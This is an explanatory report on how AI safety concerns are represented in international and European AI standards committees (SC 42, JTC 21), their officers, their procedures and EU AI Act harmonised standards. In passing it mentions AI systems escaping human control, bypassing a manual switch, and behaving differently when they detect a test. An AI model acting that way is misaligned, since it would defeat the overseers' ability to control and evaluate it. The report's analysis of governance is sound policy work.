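# How AI safety interests are represented in AI standards bodies such as ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42

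## What AI standards are and why it matters who writes them

A technical standard is a document describing an agreed way of doing something, such as measuring a quantity, making a part that fits another maker's part, or running a process so that an outsider can check it. A standards body develops these documents by a set procedure, putting each draft through rounds of comment and voting before publishing it. Anyone may follow or ignore the published text. Standards for artificial intelligence deal mostly with terms, processes and tests. One defines the field's vocabulary, another describes how an organisation should manage the risks of an AI system, and another gives methods for assessing a neural network's robustness, which is how well it keeps working when its inputs change.

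Committees of experts write AI standards. The standards body does not pay these experts, but their employers usually do, and those employers often have a stake in the result.

AI standards matter to more than specialists because some are not optional in practice. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, authorities presume that a company meets certain legal requirements if it follows the standards written for those requirements. The people who decide the wording of these standards therefore decide much of what the law demands from day to day.

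### The bodies and how they fit together

The two international organisations that matter most for AI standards are ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which covers most fields of industry, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which covers electrical and electronic technology. Their members are national bodies, one for each country, such as ANSI for the United States, BSI for the United Kingdom and DIN for Germany. Information technology spans both organisations' fields, so they run a joint committee for it, JTC 1, with subcommittees for particular subjects. SC 42 is the subcommittee for AI.

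JTC 1 proposed SC 42 at a meeting in Vladivostok, according to the committee history from ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The boards that oversee technical work at ISO and IEC took up the proposal in November 2017, and SC 42 first met in April 2018. It runs JTC 1's own programme of AI standards and gives guidance to other ISO and IEC committees that develop applications of AI. ISO's list of committees that can read SC 42's documents includes those for lifts, railways, medical equipment and the control systems of nuclear plants. A definition or risk method that SC 42 adopts can therefore end up in standards for machines that no one in SC 42 has worked on.

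SC 42's working groups, each under a convenor, draft its documents, and the national bodies vote on the result. In each country, a mirror committee decides which experts to send, what comments to make and how to vote. An engineer in Manchester who wants to change a sentence in an SC 42 draft normally starts at BSI.

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, also have national bodies as members. They set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, and experts apply to join through their national body, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards. The Danish national body administers the committee as its secretariat. According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 adopts international standards, including those of SC 42, and writes its own where European law or needs call for them.

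The two committees therefore share much of their material. The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN lets the European committee adopt an international standard unchanged. The Commission prefers this but does not always accept the result. It judged that ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for managing AI within an organisation, did not match the AI Act's quality management rules, and asked for a new European standard. The committees also differ in membership, since DIN votes in both but ANSI and the Chinese national body vote only in SC 42.

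### How a voluntary text gains force

ISO and CEN cannot compel anyone to follow a standard, but others can require it. In the simplest case, a buyer writes the standard into a contract, and a supplier who departs from it is in breach. A buyer can also ask for a certificate, for which an auditor checks that the supplier's practice meets the standard. Once enough buyers ask for the certificate, a supplier without one loses sales, even without a change in the law. Auditors need rules too, and in late 2022 SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on a standard for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

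Legislators can also refer to standards without making them binding. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable AI models, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to describe in it how they incorporate national standards, international standards and industry consensus practices. A developer that follows a standard is not presumed to have complied with the law. The usefulness of these descriptions depends on whether a demanding standard exists for the risk in question, because without one a developer can describe what its industry already does.

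The EU's mechanism is much stronger. The Commission sends CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request that lists the legal requirements to cover. The committee drafts the standard, and the national bodies vote on it. The Commission then reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The cited standard gives a presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that a product they doubt does not conform. A company may comply in another way, but it must then show for itself that it meets the requirements.

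The first standard to be cited was EN 18286, on quality management, in October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the presumption of conformity covers only Article 17 of the Act, which deals with quality management. A provider that follows EN 18286 doesn't get that presumption for the Act's other requirements, such as those on human oversight.

EU product laws sometimes let manufacturers assess their own products, without an independent assessor, but only if they have applied harmonised standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, keeps this option for products that contain high-risk AI. The manufacturer must then also have applied either harmonised standards that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or common specifications, which are technical rules adopted by the Commission. If such a standard is weak, a product can reach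 the market under it without independent assessment.

Standards have already moved the law's calendar. The Commission made its request in May 2023 and wanted the texts by April 2025; the committees missed that date and then an extended one in August 2025, as the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline records. The main rules for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation set new dates:

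- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that sorts job applications;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems within regulated products, such as medical devices.

Late standards were one stated reason for the delay, and the slow appointment of national authorities was another. Systems already on the market when the high-risk requirements start to apply must meet them only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. Late standards therefore gave companies more time to place systems on the market that may never have to meet the requirements.

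The Commission has some control over what the drafters produce. It decides which requirements a standard must cover, several EU officials follow JTC 21's meetings, and the Commission can refuse to cite the text. Each harmonised standard that it cites also carries an annex matching the standard's clauses to the Act. These controls should catch a standard that leaves a requirement out, but they are probably weaker against one that covers the requirement with an easy test. The Commission has asked the committees for specifications of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and has left them to choose the measures and thresholds that largely determine how demanding those specifications are. An official who objects to these choices at the end of the process also has to consider that objecting could cause another delay.

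### What the AI safety interest is

In this report, the AI safety interest means the concern to prevent severe harm from AI systems, including misuse of dangerous capabilities and loss of human control. European law has a similar category, "systemic risks", which providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, those that can underlie many products, must address. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists these risks: incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, models that escape human control, offensive cyber operations, manipulation of people on a harmful scale, and dangers to fundamental rights. The legal list is somewhat broader than the AI safety interest because it covers fundamental rights as a whole.

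Three concerns related to AI safety have long had their own specialists, and people can easily mistake those specialists' presence on a committee for representation of AI safety.

Product safety is about whether a product injures people or damages property. The amended AI Act defines a "safety component" in these terms, as a part meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger them.

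Functional safety is narrower and more technical. It concerns the reliability of protective functions. For example, an engineer would ask how often a sensor will fail to stop a robot arm when somebody steps too close. In April 2020, SC 42 approved a functional safety project covering AI inside a protective function, conventional protective functions around equipment that AI controls, and the use of AI to design protective functions.

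Fundamental rights are at stake when a system treats a person unfairly or intrudes on their private life. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting and credit-scoring software among its examples of high-risk uses. Such software can wrong many people without physically endangering anyone.

A general-purpose model might give a user working instructions for a chemical weapon. A search for malfunctions may find nothing, because the model did what the user asked. The model is also not part of a machine and has not discriminated against anyone. A committee could therefore include excellent people from all three of the older fields and still have nobody whose job is to think about this case. Likewise, a group of experts on catastrophic misuse would be poorly suited to protecting a job applicant's rights.

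The boundaries are less clear in practice than in definitions. The Commission's list of requested standards includes human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity, all of which bear on loss of control. In 2021 SC 42 agreed to hold a ballot on a project about the "controllability" of automated AI systems. An automation engineer may take controllability to mean that an operator can switch a machine to manual, while an AI safety researcher may want to know whether a capable system would bypass the switch. Both readings fit the title, and the people in the working group choose between them.

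Article 40 of the EU AI Act (Springlex, *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*) requires participants in standardisation to seek a balanced representation of interests and the effective participation of everyone concerned. The Act's preamble (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 121*) specifically names small and medium-sized firms, consumer organisations, and environmental and social stakeholders, but not AI safety groups. The same recital also mentions "all relevant stakeholders", and an AI safety group would have to argue that it is one of them.

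### Five kinds of representation

An interest can be "represented" on a committee in several ways, which differ a good deal in what they allow. Suppose a research institute has found that a common test for dangerous capabilities misses some of them, and it wants a standard to account for this.

With access to documents, the institute can find out that a draft relies on the test. Even this access requires some standing, because ISO publishes the titles of SC 42's projects but requires a user account to view the working documents. In Europe, the matter has reached the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced her request to the Commission in November.

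A voice in drafting lets the institute propose different wording and defend it in the working group. Its expert would join through a national body or a liaison organisation, an outside body that takes part in the committee's work but cannot vote. ISO lists three liaisons that take part in SC 42 only at working group level: the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the European Parliament, and the TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies. An organisation can also attend meetings without having a voice in drafting. The Commission's officials attend JTC 21's plenary, working group and task group meetings but take no part in drafting.

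Only national bodies can vote in SC 42. Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation and the European Commission are liaison organisations and cannot vote. To influence a vote, the institute would have to persuade its country's mirror committee, and this would affect only one national vote among many.

Officers influence how the work proceeds. Convenors lead the discussion in working groups, project editors hold the draft and write in the agreed changes, and chairs run the committee. Officers can also serve for a long time. Wael William Diab, whom ANSI put forward, has chaired SC 42 since it was founded, and his current term runs to the end of 2027. If the institute's expert became project editor, she would see every proposed change and prepare the wording that others react to, though she could not simply write her own view into the text.

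Influence over which standards are started comes before all of this, because nobody can improve a standard that does not exist. National bodies have this influence when they propose and vote on new projects. The Commission has it too, because it decides what to request from JTC 21, although it has no vote there. For AI safety, this may be the stage where most is still undecided. Article 40 allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models as well as for high-risk systems, but according to European Parliament Research, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. It points providers of these models to a voluntary code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. The members of JTC 21 could start a standard for these models themselves, but it would not give that presumption without a request from the Commission.

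## Who sits on the management bodies and what they decide

SC 42 is part of a five-level hierarchy. From top to bottom, the levels are the governing bodies of ISO and IEC, their two technical management boards, the joint committee JTC 1, SC 42 itself, and its working groups. National bodies fill nearly all the seats above the working groups, so one organisation can hold positions at several levels. ANSI, for instance, runs the secretariats of both JTC 1 and SC 42.

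The *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026) has been the single rulebook for this work since 5 October 2026, when it replaced an older edition and the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements.

### From the ISO Council to the working group

The ISO Council and the IEC Board, the top governing bodies, deal with strategy and money and very rarely with a particular standard. National bodies elect the members of both, normally for three years, although ISO keeps standing seats for its largest contributors, including ANSI and China's national body, SAC.

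One level down, ISO's Technical Management Board and IEC's Standardization Management Board hold most of the power over committees. Each has 15 members, who come from national bodies and also normally serve three years. Each board creates technical committees, approves their scopes and work programmes, appoints their chairs, decides which national body gets each secretariat, and considers appeals. Creating a joint committee such as JTC 1 requires both boards to agree.

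Much of what the management bodies decide is routine. In resolutions of January 2026, ISO's board approved a new subcommittee on human dignity and assigned its secretariat to BSI (ISO, 2026). The board also appointed Laura Lindsay, ANSI's nominee, as chair of JTC 1 for 2027 to 2029.

Each member country has one vote in JTC 1. Members can create a subcommittee by a two-thirds vote, which the management boards must ratify. Members also set the subcommittee's title and scope and approve its chair. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Plenary* (2026) records that JTC 1 appointed the next chairs of two subcommittees at its May meeting in São Paulo and disbanded a group that coordinated work on data management.

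Besides approving proposals, a management board can get a subject added to a committee's programme of work before the committee has written anything. When JTC 1 proposed SC 42, ISO's management board reviewed the plan and sent back comments. SC 42 responded at its first meeting, in Beijing, with a resolution that added societal concerns to its programme of work, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). The board approved the resolution, and ISO and IEC finished setting up the committee in May 2018.

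SC 42 had 49 P-members and 26 O-members in September 2025. The P-members create working groups, choose their convenors and decide which projects to take on, within the scope JTC 1 has set.

P-members and certain liaison organisations appoint the experts who make up the working groups. An expert from a P-member serves in a personal capacity and doesn't have to repeat a national position. Appointments have no fixed term, but the convenor has to report experts who are persistently inactive. If their national body gives no satisfactory answer, ISO or IEC removes them, and the national body can't reappoint them to that group for a year. A working group reaches its recommendations by consensus and sends them to SC 42.

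The new rules make working groups more important. Until now, a committee could run a project without one. In a May 2026 circular, ISO (2026) told committees that every active project must have a working group by April 2027 or face cancellation. A working group convenor will therefore oversee every draft.

### The European boards

CEN and CENELEC each have a technical board, and every national member chooses a permanent delegate to sit on it. Like their international counterparts, the boards create committees and allocate secretariats. According to CEN-CENELEC, CEN's senior technical officer is Iuliana Chilea, who also runs the Romanian national body.

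The boards can also set up a strategic advisory group to find out whether Europe needs standards on a topic. The boards appoint the group's chair, a national member provides the secretariat, and the group must report within two years (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). It can't write standards itself. If the boards wanted advice on standards for general-purpose models, such a group would be an obvious way to get it, and the choice of chair would matter a good deal.

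The clearest example of what the boards can do comes from JTC 21. In October 2025, with the standards for the AI Act badly late, the boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called an exceptional package of measures. They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments". The boards also allowed drafts to skip the last ballot, the Formal Vote, if the public enquiry before it went well. In that case JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

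CEN and CENELEC defended the decision as a balance between speed and inclusiveness, and they had consulted the Annex III organisations beforehand. The enquiry also stayed open to all national members and stakeholders. But the decision gave a few people more influence. Only experts who were already active could join the drafting group, which excluded newcomers with new concerns. If a national body approved a draft in the enquiry but asked for a stricter test, that test might not appear until a second edition, perhaps years after companies had begun to rely on the first.

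In a webinar, CEN (2026) said its technical board has handed three decisions to the committees that CEN leads. These committees now decide, without consulting the board, whether to withdraw a published document, remove a standard's link to legislation, or request a second formal vote on a harmonised standard.

### How the offices are filled

JTC 1 can't create a subcommittee until a national body offers to run its secretariat. JTC 1 allocates the secretariat, but if two or more national bodies want it, the management boards decide. The chosen body must intend to take an active part in the committee and have the staff and money for the job. It then appoints a committee manager to do the daily work. The Directives set no term for a secretariat, so a national body keeps it until it gives a year's notice or the parent committee votes by majority to take it away for persistent failure.

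The secretariat nominates the chair, and two-thirds of the parent committee's voting P-members must approve. A chair serves for up to six years, with extensions of up to three years. The new rules encourage but don't require secretariats to look for candidates outside their own country. They also let committees appoint vice-chairs, who must have real duties but have no right to succeed the chair.

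No one may chair the same committee for more than nine years. Wael William Diab has chaired SC 42 from the start, so the limit should prevent another extension when his term ends in December 2027. ISO's head office asks a committee's secretariat for its plans twelve months before the chair's term ends, so ANSI, which is SC 42's secretariat, should be asked around the end of 2026. Its answer will go to the P-members of JTC 1. Anyone with views on who should lead SC 42 for the following six years is more likely to be heard before ANSI makes its nomination than afterwards.

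Convenors serve terms of up to three years, with no limit on the number of terms. The committee appoints them, and their national body confirms the appointment. Before each appointment or reappointment, the committee manager must now allow at least six weeks for other candidates to come forward. The committee needs to vote only if there is more than one candidate, so an incumbent may stay for many years if nobody else stands.

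Each project also has a leader, who runs the work from the first draft to publication. Whoever proposes the project nominates the leader, and the committee normally has that nomination when it makes the appointment. The committee can also appoint a project editor from the group's members to maintain the text; otherwise, the leader edits it. SC 42 was reappointing project editors as early as 2020, although ISO's circular presents the role as new.

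All these officers must act "in a purely international capacity", which means putting aside the position of their own country, and a chair may not also serve as a national delegate to the same committee. This wording does not cover loyalty to an employer, which is probably more pressing for many officers. Codes of conduct apply to everyone who takes part, and CEN-CENELEC (2026) asks for impartiality in its training for new officers and warns against collusive or dominant behaviour. It would still be hard to show that a convenor had let a discussion run on because the delay suited her company.

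### Who holds them now

In 2026 ISO still listed ANSI as SC 42's secretariat and Diab as its chair. The convenors and committee manager below come from the committee's September 2025 business plan. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) identified Danish Standards as the secretariat, and in August CEN-CENELEC (2026) identified Sebastian Hallensleben as JTC 21's chair.

| Office | Holder | National body |
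|---|---|---|
| SC 42 chair | Wael William Diab | ANSI (United States) |
| SC 42 committee manager | Heather Benko | ANSI (United States) |
| Working group 1, foundational standards | Marta Janczarski | NSAI (Ireland) |
| Working group 2, data | David Boyd | ANSI (United States) |
| Working group 3, trustworthiness | David Filip | NSAI (Ireland) |
| Working group 4, use cases and applications | Nobuhiro Hosokawa | JISC (Japan) |
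| Working group 5, computational approaches | Ning Sun | SAC (China) |
| JTC 21 secretariat | Danish Standards | Danish Standards (Denmark) |
| JTC 21 chair | Sebastian Hallensleben | |

SC 42 also runs six joint working groups with other committees. SC 42's convenors for these groups come from Britain, Japan, Italy, France, Switzerland and Ireland. The two groups closest to AI safety are probably the testing group, under Adam Smith of Britain, and the functional safety group, under Riccardo Mariani of Italy.

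The business plan lists each officer's national body but not their employer, so a reader can learn that a convenor came through the Irish national body but not which company, university or agency pays her. Diab's public biography is not much more specific. Quality Digest's *Wael William Diab* describes him as a business and technology strategist with more than 25 years' experience at leading Silicon Valley companies. This identifies his industry but doesn't show whether he has a current stake in any particular standard.

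### What an officer can do without a vote

The chair of SC 42 has no vote. If a vote is tied, the committee must keep discussing the question. Most of the chair's powers concern the timing and order of the committee's work.

The secretariat draws up the agenda, circulates documents, drafts resolutions and writes the minutes. It can also propose that the committee cancel a project that is very late or seems to lack support. These tasks give the secretariat some influence over the committee's discussions, though not the power to decide what a standard requires. Topics at the end of a full agenda get less time, and delegates who want to change a resolution start from the secretariat's wording.

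The chair and the secretariat also review a proposal for a new standard before the members vote on it, checking that it is complete and fits the committee's scope and existing work. They may add comments and recommendations to the form. The chair can shorten the ballot from twelve weeks to eight after consulting the secretariat, ISO's head office and the proposer. A shorter ballot is less convenient for a national body that has to gather volunteers than for one with staff ready to respond.

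Later, the chair can decide with the secretariat and the convenor or project leader to skip the committee stage, which is the main opportunity for national bodies to comment on a draft's technical content. The Directives advise against this where it could compromise consensus, which is partly for the chair to judge. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, so the chair leads the committee in deciding whether an objection is still serious enough to hold up the text.

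Convenors may invite a guest with relevant expertise to up to two meetings, after notifying the guest's national body. This could be very useful for AI safety. For example, a convenor working on a testing standard could invite a researcher who had studied how models behave when they detect a test. The researcher would have to join as an expert to attend a third meeting, but two might be enough to change a draft.

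Officers can also encourage new work. SC 42's leaders held discussions with several outside organisations that have liaison status, and afterwards the OECD proposed a project that is now in the committee's programme. The officers could not have adopted the project themselves, but they found a proposer, which a committee with a full programme might never have done.

Each SC 42 working group also plans its future work every year, and in 2025 Diab designed the template. Working group 5 placed a "potential AGI related topic" in the column for work five or more years away, so the topic would come up in 2030 at the earliest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The plan isn't binding, and a national body could propose a standard on the subject at any time. But proposers must now show how their project fits the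 committee's strategic business plan, or explain why it doesn't, so a postponed topic starts at a slight disadvantage.

### The United States, China and the rest

Governments care about these posts partly for the prestige and partly because they expect an officer to learn early what other countries want. China has pursued them at the highest level, and Chinese nationals were president of ISO from 2015 to 2017 and of IEC from 2020 to 2022. China and the United States also put forward committee chairs, and the ISO board's appointments for 2026 include nominees of their national standards bodies, SAC and ANSI.

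In AI standards, the United States has a stronger formal position than China. ANSI holds the secretariat and chair of SC 42. It also runs the secretariat of JTC 1, the parent committee, which its nominee will chair from 2027. China hosted SC 42's first meeting, and Chinese experts led one of the early study groups, but in September 2025 the only SC 42 convenorship China held was that of working group 5.

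The other posts on the list were spread well beyond the United States and China. Of the eleven convenors SC 42 had appointed to its own and joint groups, three came through Ireland, more than through the United States and China combined. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists eleven projects for which SC 42 reappointed editors in October 2020. Eight had editors from Britain, Germany or France, the other three had editors from India, Japan and China, and none had an American editor.

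Countries tend to keep an office once they have it. New convenors came from the same country as their predecessors in working group 2 (United States), working group 4 (Japan) and working group 5 (China). The new Japanese and Chinese convenors had already served as their groups' secretaries. This continuity may reflect national strategy, but it would also happen without one, because the secretary knows the files and a national body that already pays for the work may be willing to keep paying. Working group 1, however, moved from Canada to Ireland between late 2024 and September 2025.

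European officers deal with both the United States and China. In July 2026 Hallensleben gave a keynote on European AI standards at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. CEN-CENELEC described the keynote as strengthening European engagement with China. JTC 21 adopts texts from SC 42, so holding office in SC 42 also gives the United States or China some influence over European standards.

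### Whether holding office amounts to control

Control of SC 42 would mean being able to pass a standard that most other members opposed, or block one that they wanted. The rules make it very difficult for the United States to use its offices to pass one. ANSI has one vote on the text, like every other national body. The editor must follow the group's instructions. The secretariat must show decisions to the meeting in writing for confirmation and post them within 48 hours, which leaves little room to misreport them in the minutes. Members who vote against a new project must give a reason, but the secretariat may not discount a vote because it thinks the reason is weak.

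Members can also replace officers. SC 42 decides whether to change a convenor, even if the convenor's national body disagrees. JTC 1 can reallocate the secretariat only for persistent failure to do the job, so a secretariat that is efficient but slightly partial would probably keep its role.

A national body that believes SC 42 has broken the rules can appeal against its decision to JTC 1, then to the management boards, and finally to the ISO Council or IEC Board. In the best-known JTC 1 case, the national bodies of Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed in 2008 against the approval of Office Open XML, a document format from Microsoft. The two management boards rejected the appeals, and ISO and IEC published the standard later that year. Since four national bodies could not stop the standard, an appeal is unlikely to help a group that has already lost the vote.

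An AI safety institute would also have to persuade a national body to bring the appeal. Many of the national bodies that took part in the original decision would hear the appeal, and ANSI would be the secretariat at both levels. The people reviewing a decision are therefore often close colleagues of the people who made it. This doesn't prove bias, since JTC 1's members decide the appeal, not its secretariat.

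The checks work less well against delay and neglect. A national body would find it difficult to appeal on the grounds that a topic came up late in the afternoon, or that nobody phoned a likely proposer. This gives the officers influence, and the United States could slow down a standard it disliked without breaking any rule. Other countries can respond by submitting their own proposal, nominating a project leader and sending experts to do the work. They can make good progress this way even under an unenthusiastic chair, but probably not by merely complaining about the chair.

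## How a project is started and its scope fixed

SC 42 starts a standard by voting on a new work item proposal, a form that describes the proposed document. If the members approve it, the committee has a project with a title, a scope and a leader. The scope is usually a few lines long, but the drafters have to work within it. A convenor can reject a sound suggestion because it falls outside the scope, so anyone who wants a standard to address a particular danger should get involved before the ballot.

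### Who can propose a standard

The Directives have long allowed proposals from national bodies, the committee's own secretariat, other committees, the management boards, and the heads of ISO and IEC. Category A liaison organisations, which follow the work of the whole committee, can also submit them. Companies and research institutes can't, so an AI safety institute would need its national body or a category A liaison to put its idea forward. ISO lists MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, among SC 42's category A liaisons.

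Ideas often circulate for some time before anyone formally proposes a project. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) lists their sources, including national bodies, yearly planning in the working groups, liaisons, and a collection of more than 185 examples of AI in use. The committee also runs a workshop twice a year, with about 800 registrations each time. Workshops are open to people outside the committee, so they are probably the easiest place for a newcomer to raise a subject, though nobody there is obliged to act on it.

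The proposal form is short. An old version, ISO/IEC's *Proposal for a New Project*, asked for a title, a scope, and a purpose and justification. The title had to give the subject and the type of standard, such as terminology, methods of test or performance requirements. So the proposer has to decide at the outset which type the committee will write. The proposer should also attach a first draft, or at least an outline. A proposer who brings a good twenty-page draft has a large advantage, because the other members will mostly react to that draft.

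### What the ballot requires

A proposal needs both votes and people. Hamaoka (2024), in *ISO/IEC Directives Part 1 & ISO Supplement (2024)*, set out the two conditions as they stood that year:

- two-thirds of the P-members voting must approve the proposal;
- four or five P-members must commit themselves to active work by nominating experts.

The number of P-members that must nominate experts depends on the committee's size, and for one as large as SC 42 it is five. The 2026 edition of the Directives may have changed the details.

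If all 49 of SC 42's P-members voted yes or no, a proposal would need 33 yes votes, so 17 opponents could stop it. A proposal with 40 yes votes would still fail if only three of those countries nominated experts, because it needs nominations from five countries that voted yes.

For AI safety proposals, the condition on experts is probably harder to meet than the vote. SC 42's members approve new work readily. The committee added 23 projects in the year to September 2024, when it had 44 under way. Voting in favour takes a national body very little effort, but to nominate an expert it must find someone who knows the subject and whose employer will pay for years of meetings. Few countries are likely to have such a person for loss of control. An institute planning a proposal should therefore look for experts in five countries before it asks anyone for a vote. The condition is still sensible,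 because a project without experts would make no progress and the committee would eventually cancel it.

### How Europe chooses its subjects

The European Commission chooses the subjects of harmonised standards, and it has made two standardisation requests for the AI Act. It made the first in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal, and replaced it with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025).

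The Commission gave two reasons for the new request: the final text of the Act differed from the proposal, and the work was badly late. It kept the scope of the standards as it was. Both requests cover the same ten subjects:

1. risk management;
2. the quality and governance of datasets;
3. record keeping through logs;
4. transparency and information for users;
5. human oversight;
6. accuracy;
7. robustness;
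8. cybersecurity;
9. quality management by providers, including monitoring after a system reaches the market;
10. conformity assessment, which means checking that a system or its provider meets the requirements.

The new deadline was only ten weeks after the decision, so the Commission clearly meant the committees to finish drafts they already had. The Commission also told them to report every three months.

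A request involves fewer people than an SC 42 proposal and leaves the drafters less freedom. CEN and CENELEC can refuse a request or ask the Commission to adjust its scope later. Before issuing the second request, the Commission consulted the European standards bodies, the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, and the stakeholder organisations that receive EU funding. AI safety groups are not among the funded organisations, so they would have to reach the Commission another way or persuade one of the bodies it consults.

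Three passages in the 2025 request affect how much a drafter could do about severe harm, even under a promising heading such as robustness. The first limits the standards to risks that arise from the design and development of high-risk systems "in view of their intended purpose". A chatbot that helps a user make a weapon has probably departed from its intended purpose, and it may not be a high-risk system at all. The limit isn't absolute, because the Act does make providers of high-risk systems consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

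The standards must also reflect the state of the art, which the Commission describes as accepted good practice that need not include research "still in an experimental stage". Many tests for dangerous capabilities are at that stage. A drafter who proposed one could expect others to object, sometimes correctly, that the method was not mature enough.

The third passage requires CEN and CENELEC to gather relevant experts on fundamental rights and the protection of personal data. The request contains no similar requirement for experts on misuse of dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

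The request expires on 28 February 2027. If the Commission replaces it, it will have to consult again on what the standards should cover.

### What different kinds of standard require

Suppose a company has built a model that might help a user make a virus more dangerous. A standard could deal with this in at least three ways, each placing very different obligations on the company.

| Kind of standard | What the company must do | What the company still decides |
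|---|---|---|
| Management of an organisation | Make someone responsible for the risk, assess it, record the assessment and review it | How much risk is acceptable |
| Test method | Run the test in the prescribed way and report the result | Whether to release the model after a bad result |
| Limit on a product | Keep the model's result below a set value | How to get below it |

A company could follow the management standard faithfully and still release the model, provided that it had assessed the risk and recorded its reasons. An auditor would check that the assessment took place, but might have no grounds to object to its conclusion. A test method lets regulators and buyers compare results between companies. Models can fail only if the standard also sets a limit, and even a strict limit will stop very little if the test is easy.

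Committees have good reasons to prefer the first two kinds. Dozens of countries would have to agree on a number, which would suit some uses and not others, and a new generation of models could make it obsolete before publication. A management standard applies to both hospitals and banks, and it goes out of date slowly.

Under the Commission's request on accuracy, the standard must make providers select, declare and measure their own accuracy metrics and levels. The committee should set metrics for particular kinds of system "where justified". A provider can therefore choose both the metric and the level, unless the committee decides that a common metric is justified.

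The European Commission tries to steer drafters towards requirements for products. It told the European Ombudsman that its reviewers use a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. Under one criterion, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources; under another, tests should be reproducible. In February 2025, officials applied the checklist to all the draft standards for the AI Act and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. The checklist is hard to apply to quality management because Article 17 of the Act concerns how a provider organises its work.

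### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not satisfy the AI Act

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission also said it had rejected ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management standard, for Article 17 because it found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems.

ISO/IEC 42001 follows the shared template for ISO's management standards, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, whether good or bad. The EU AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and that harm often falls on people outside the company.

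A supplier's software for sorting job applications, for example, may be rejecting older applicants unfairly. Under the ISO definition, the supplier can consider how this uncertainty affects its own objectives, through lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps faster sales, whereas under the Act's definition it has to start with the applicant who loses the chance of a job. A careful company might fix the fault under either definition, but the decisions are more likely to differ when the fix would cost the supplier more than it expects to lose. ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to assess the effects of their systems on individuals and society, but each organisation sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable.

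JTC 21's replacement, EN 18286, uses the Act's definition. The draft released for public comment, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), defines harm as injury or damage to health, interference with fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment. To judge the severity of a risk to fundamental rights, a provider must consider how many people it affects, whether the harm can be remedied, and whether those at risk are under 18.

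The draft also defines quality differently from ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, where quality includes meeting customers' expectations. In the draft, quality means fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so satisfying customers is not enough.

Much of the structure still comes from ISO. An annex matches the draft's clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and several clauses on management are modified versions of the ISO text, with objectives based on different criteria. The annex lists no counterpart for the strategy for complying with regulation. The draft keeps something close to the older sense of risk in one place, the planning clause, which deals with the risk that the quality management system itself will fail. A note distinguishes this from the risks of the AI system.

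This overlap gives critics of the decision a reasonable argument, because a company that sells worldwide may now need an ISO certificate for its customers and a second, similar set of documents for Europe. The Commission could have accepted ISO/IEC 42001 with a European annex. However, the meaning of risk affects decisions throughout a management system, and an annex would have had to override many of them. If the Commission had accepted a standard that let companies weigh harm to others against their own objectives, an authority would have had to start by presuming that a company doing so complied with Article 17. The Commission probably made the right choice, even though it delayed the work and added to companies' costs.

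### How EN 18286 became the first cited standard

A JTC 21 working group on operational aspects wrote the draft. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286* shows that the draft was due for public enquiry by 10 September 2025 but entered it on 30 October. The technical boards had just allowed delayed drafts to skip the Formal Vote. This draft still went through the vote, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*.

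The standard was published by the end of July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The last stage, from the start of the enquiry to citation, took just under a year, and by then the original request was more than three years old.

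The scope became more specific after the enquiry draft, which covered organisations that provide AI systems. The final text still covers them, but it is primarily for those that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*.

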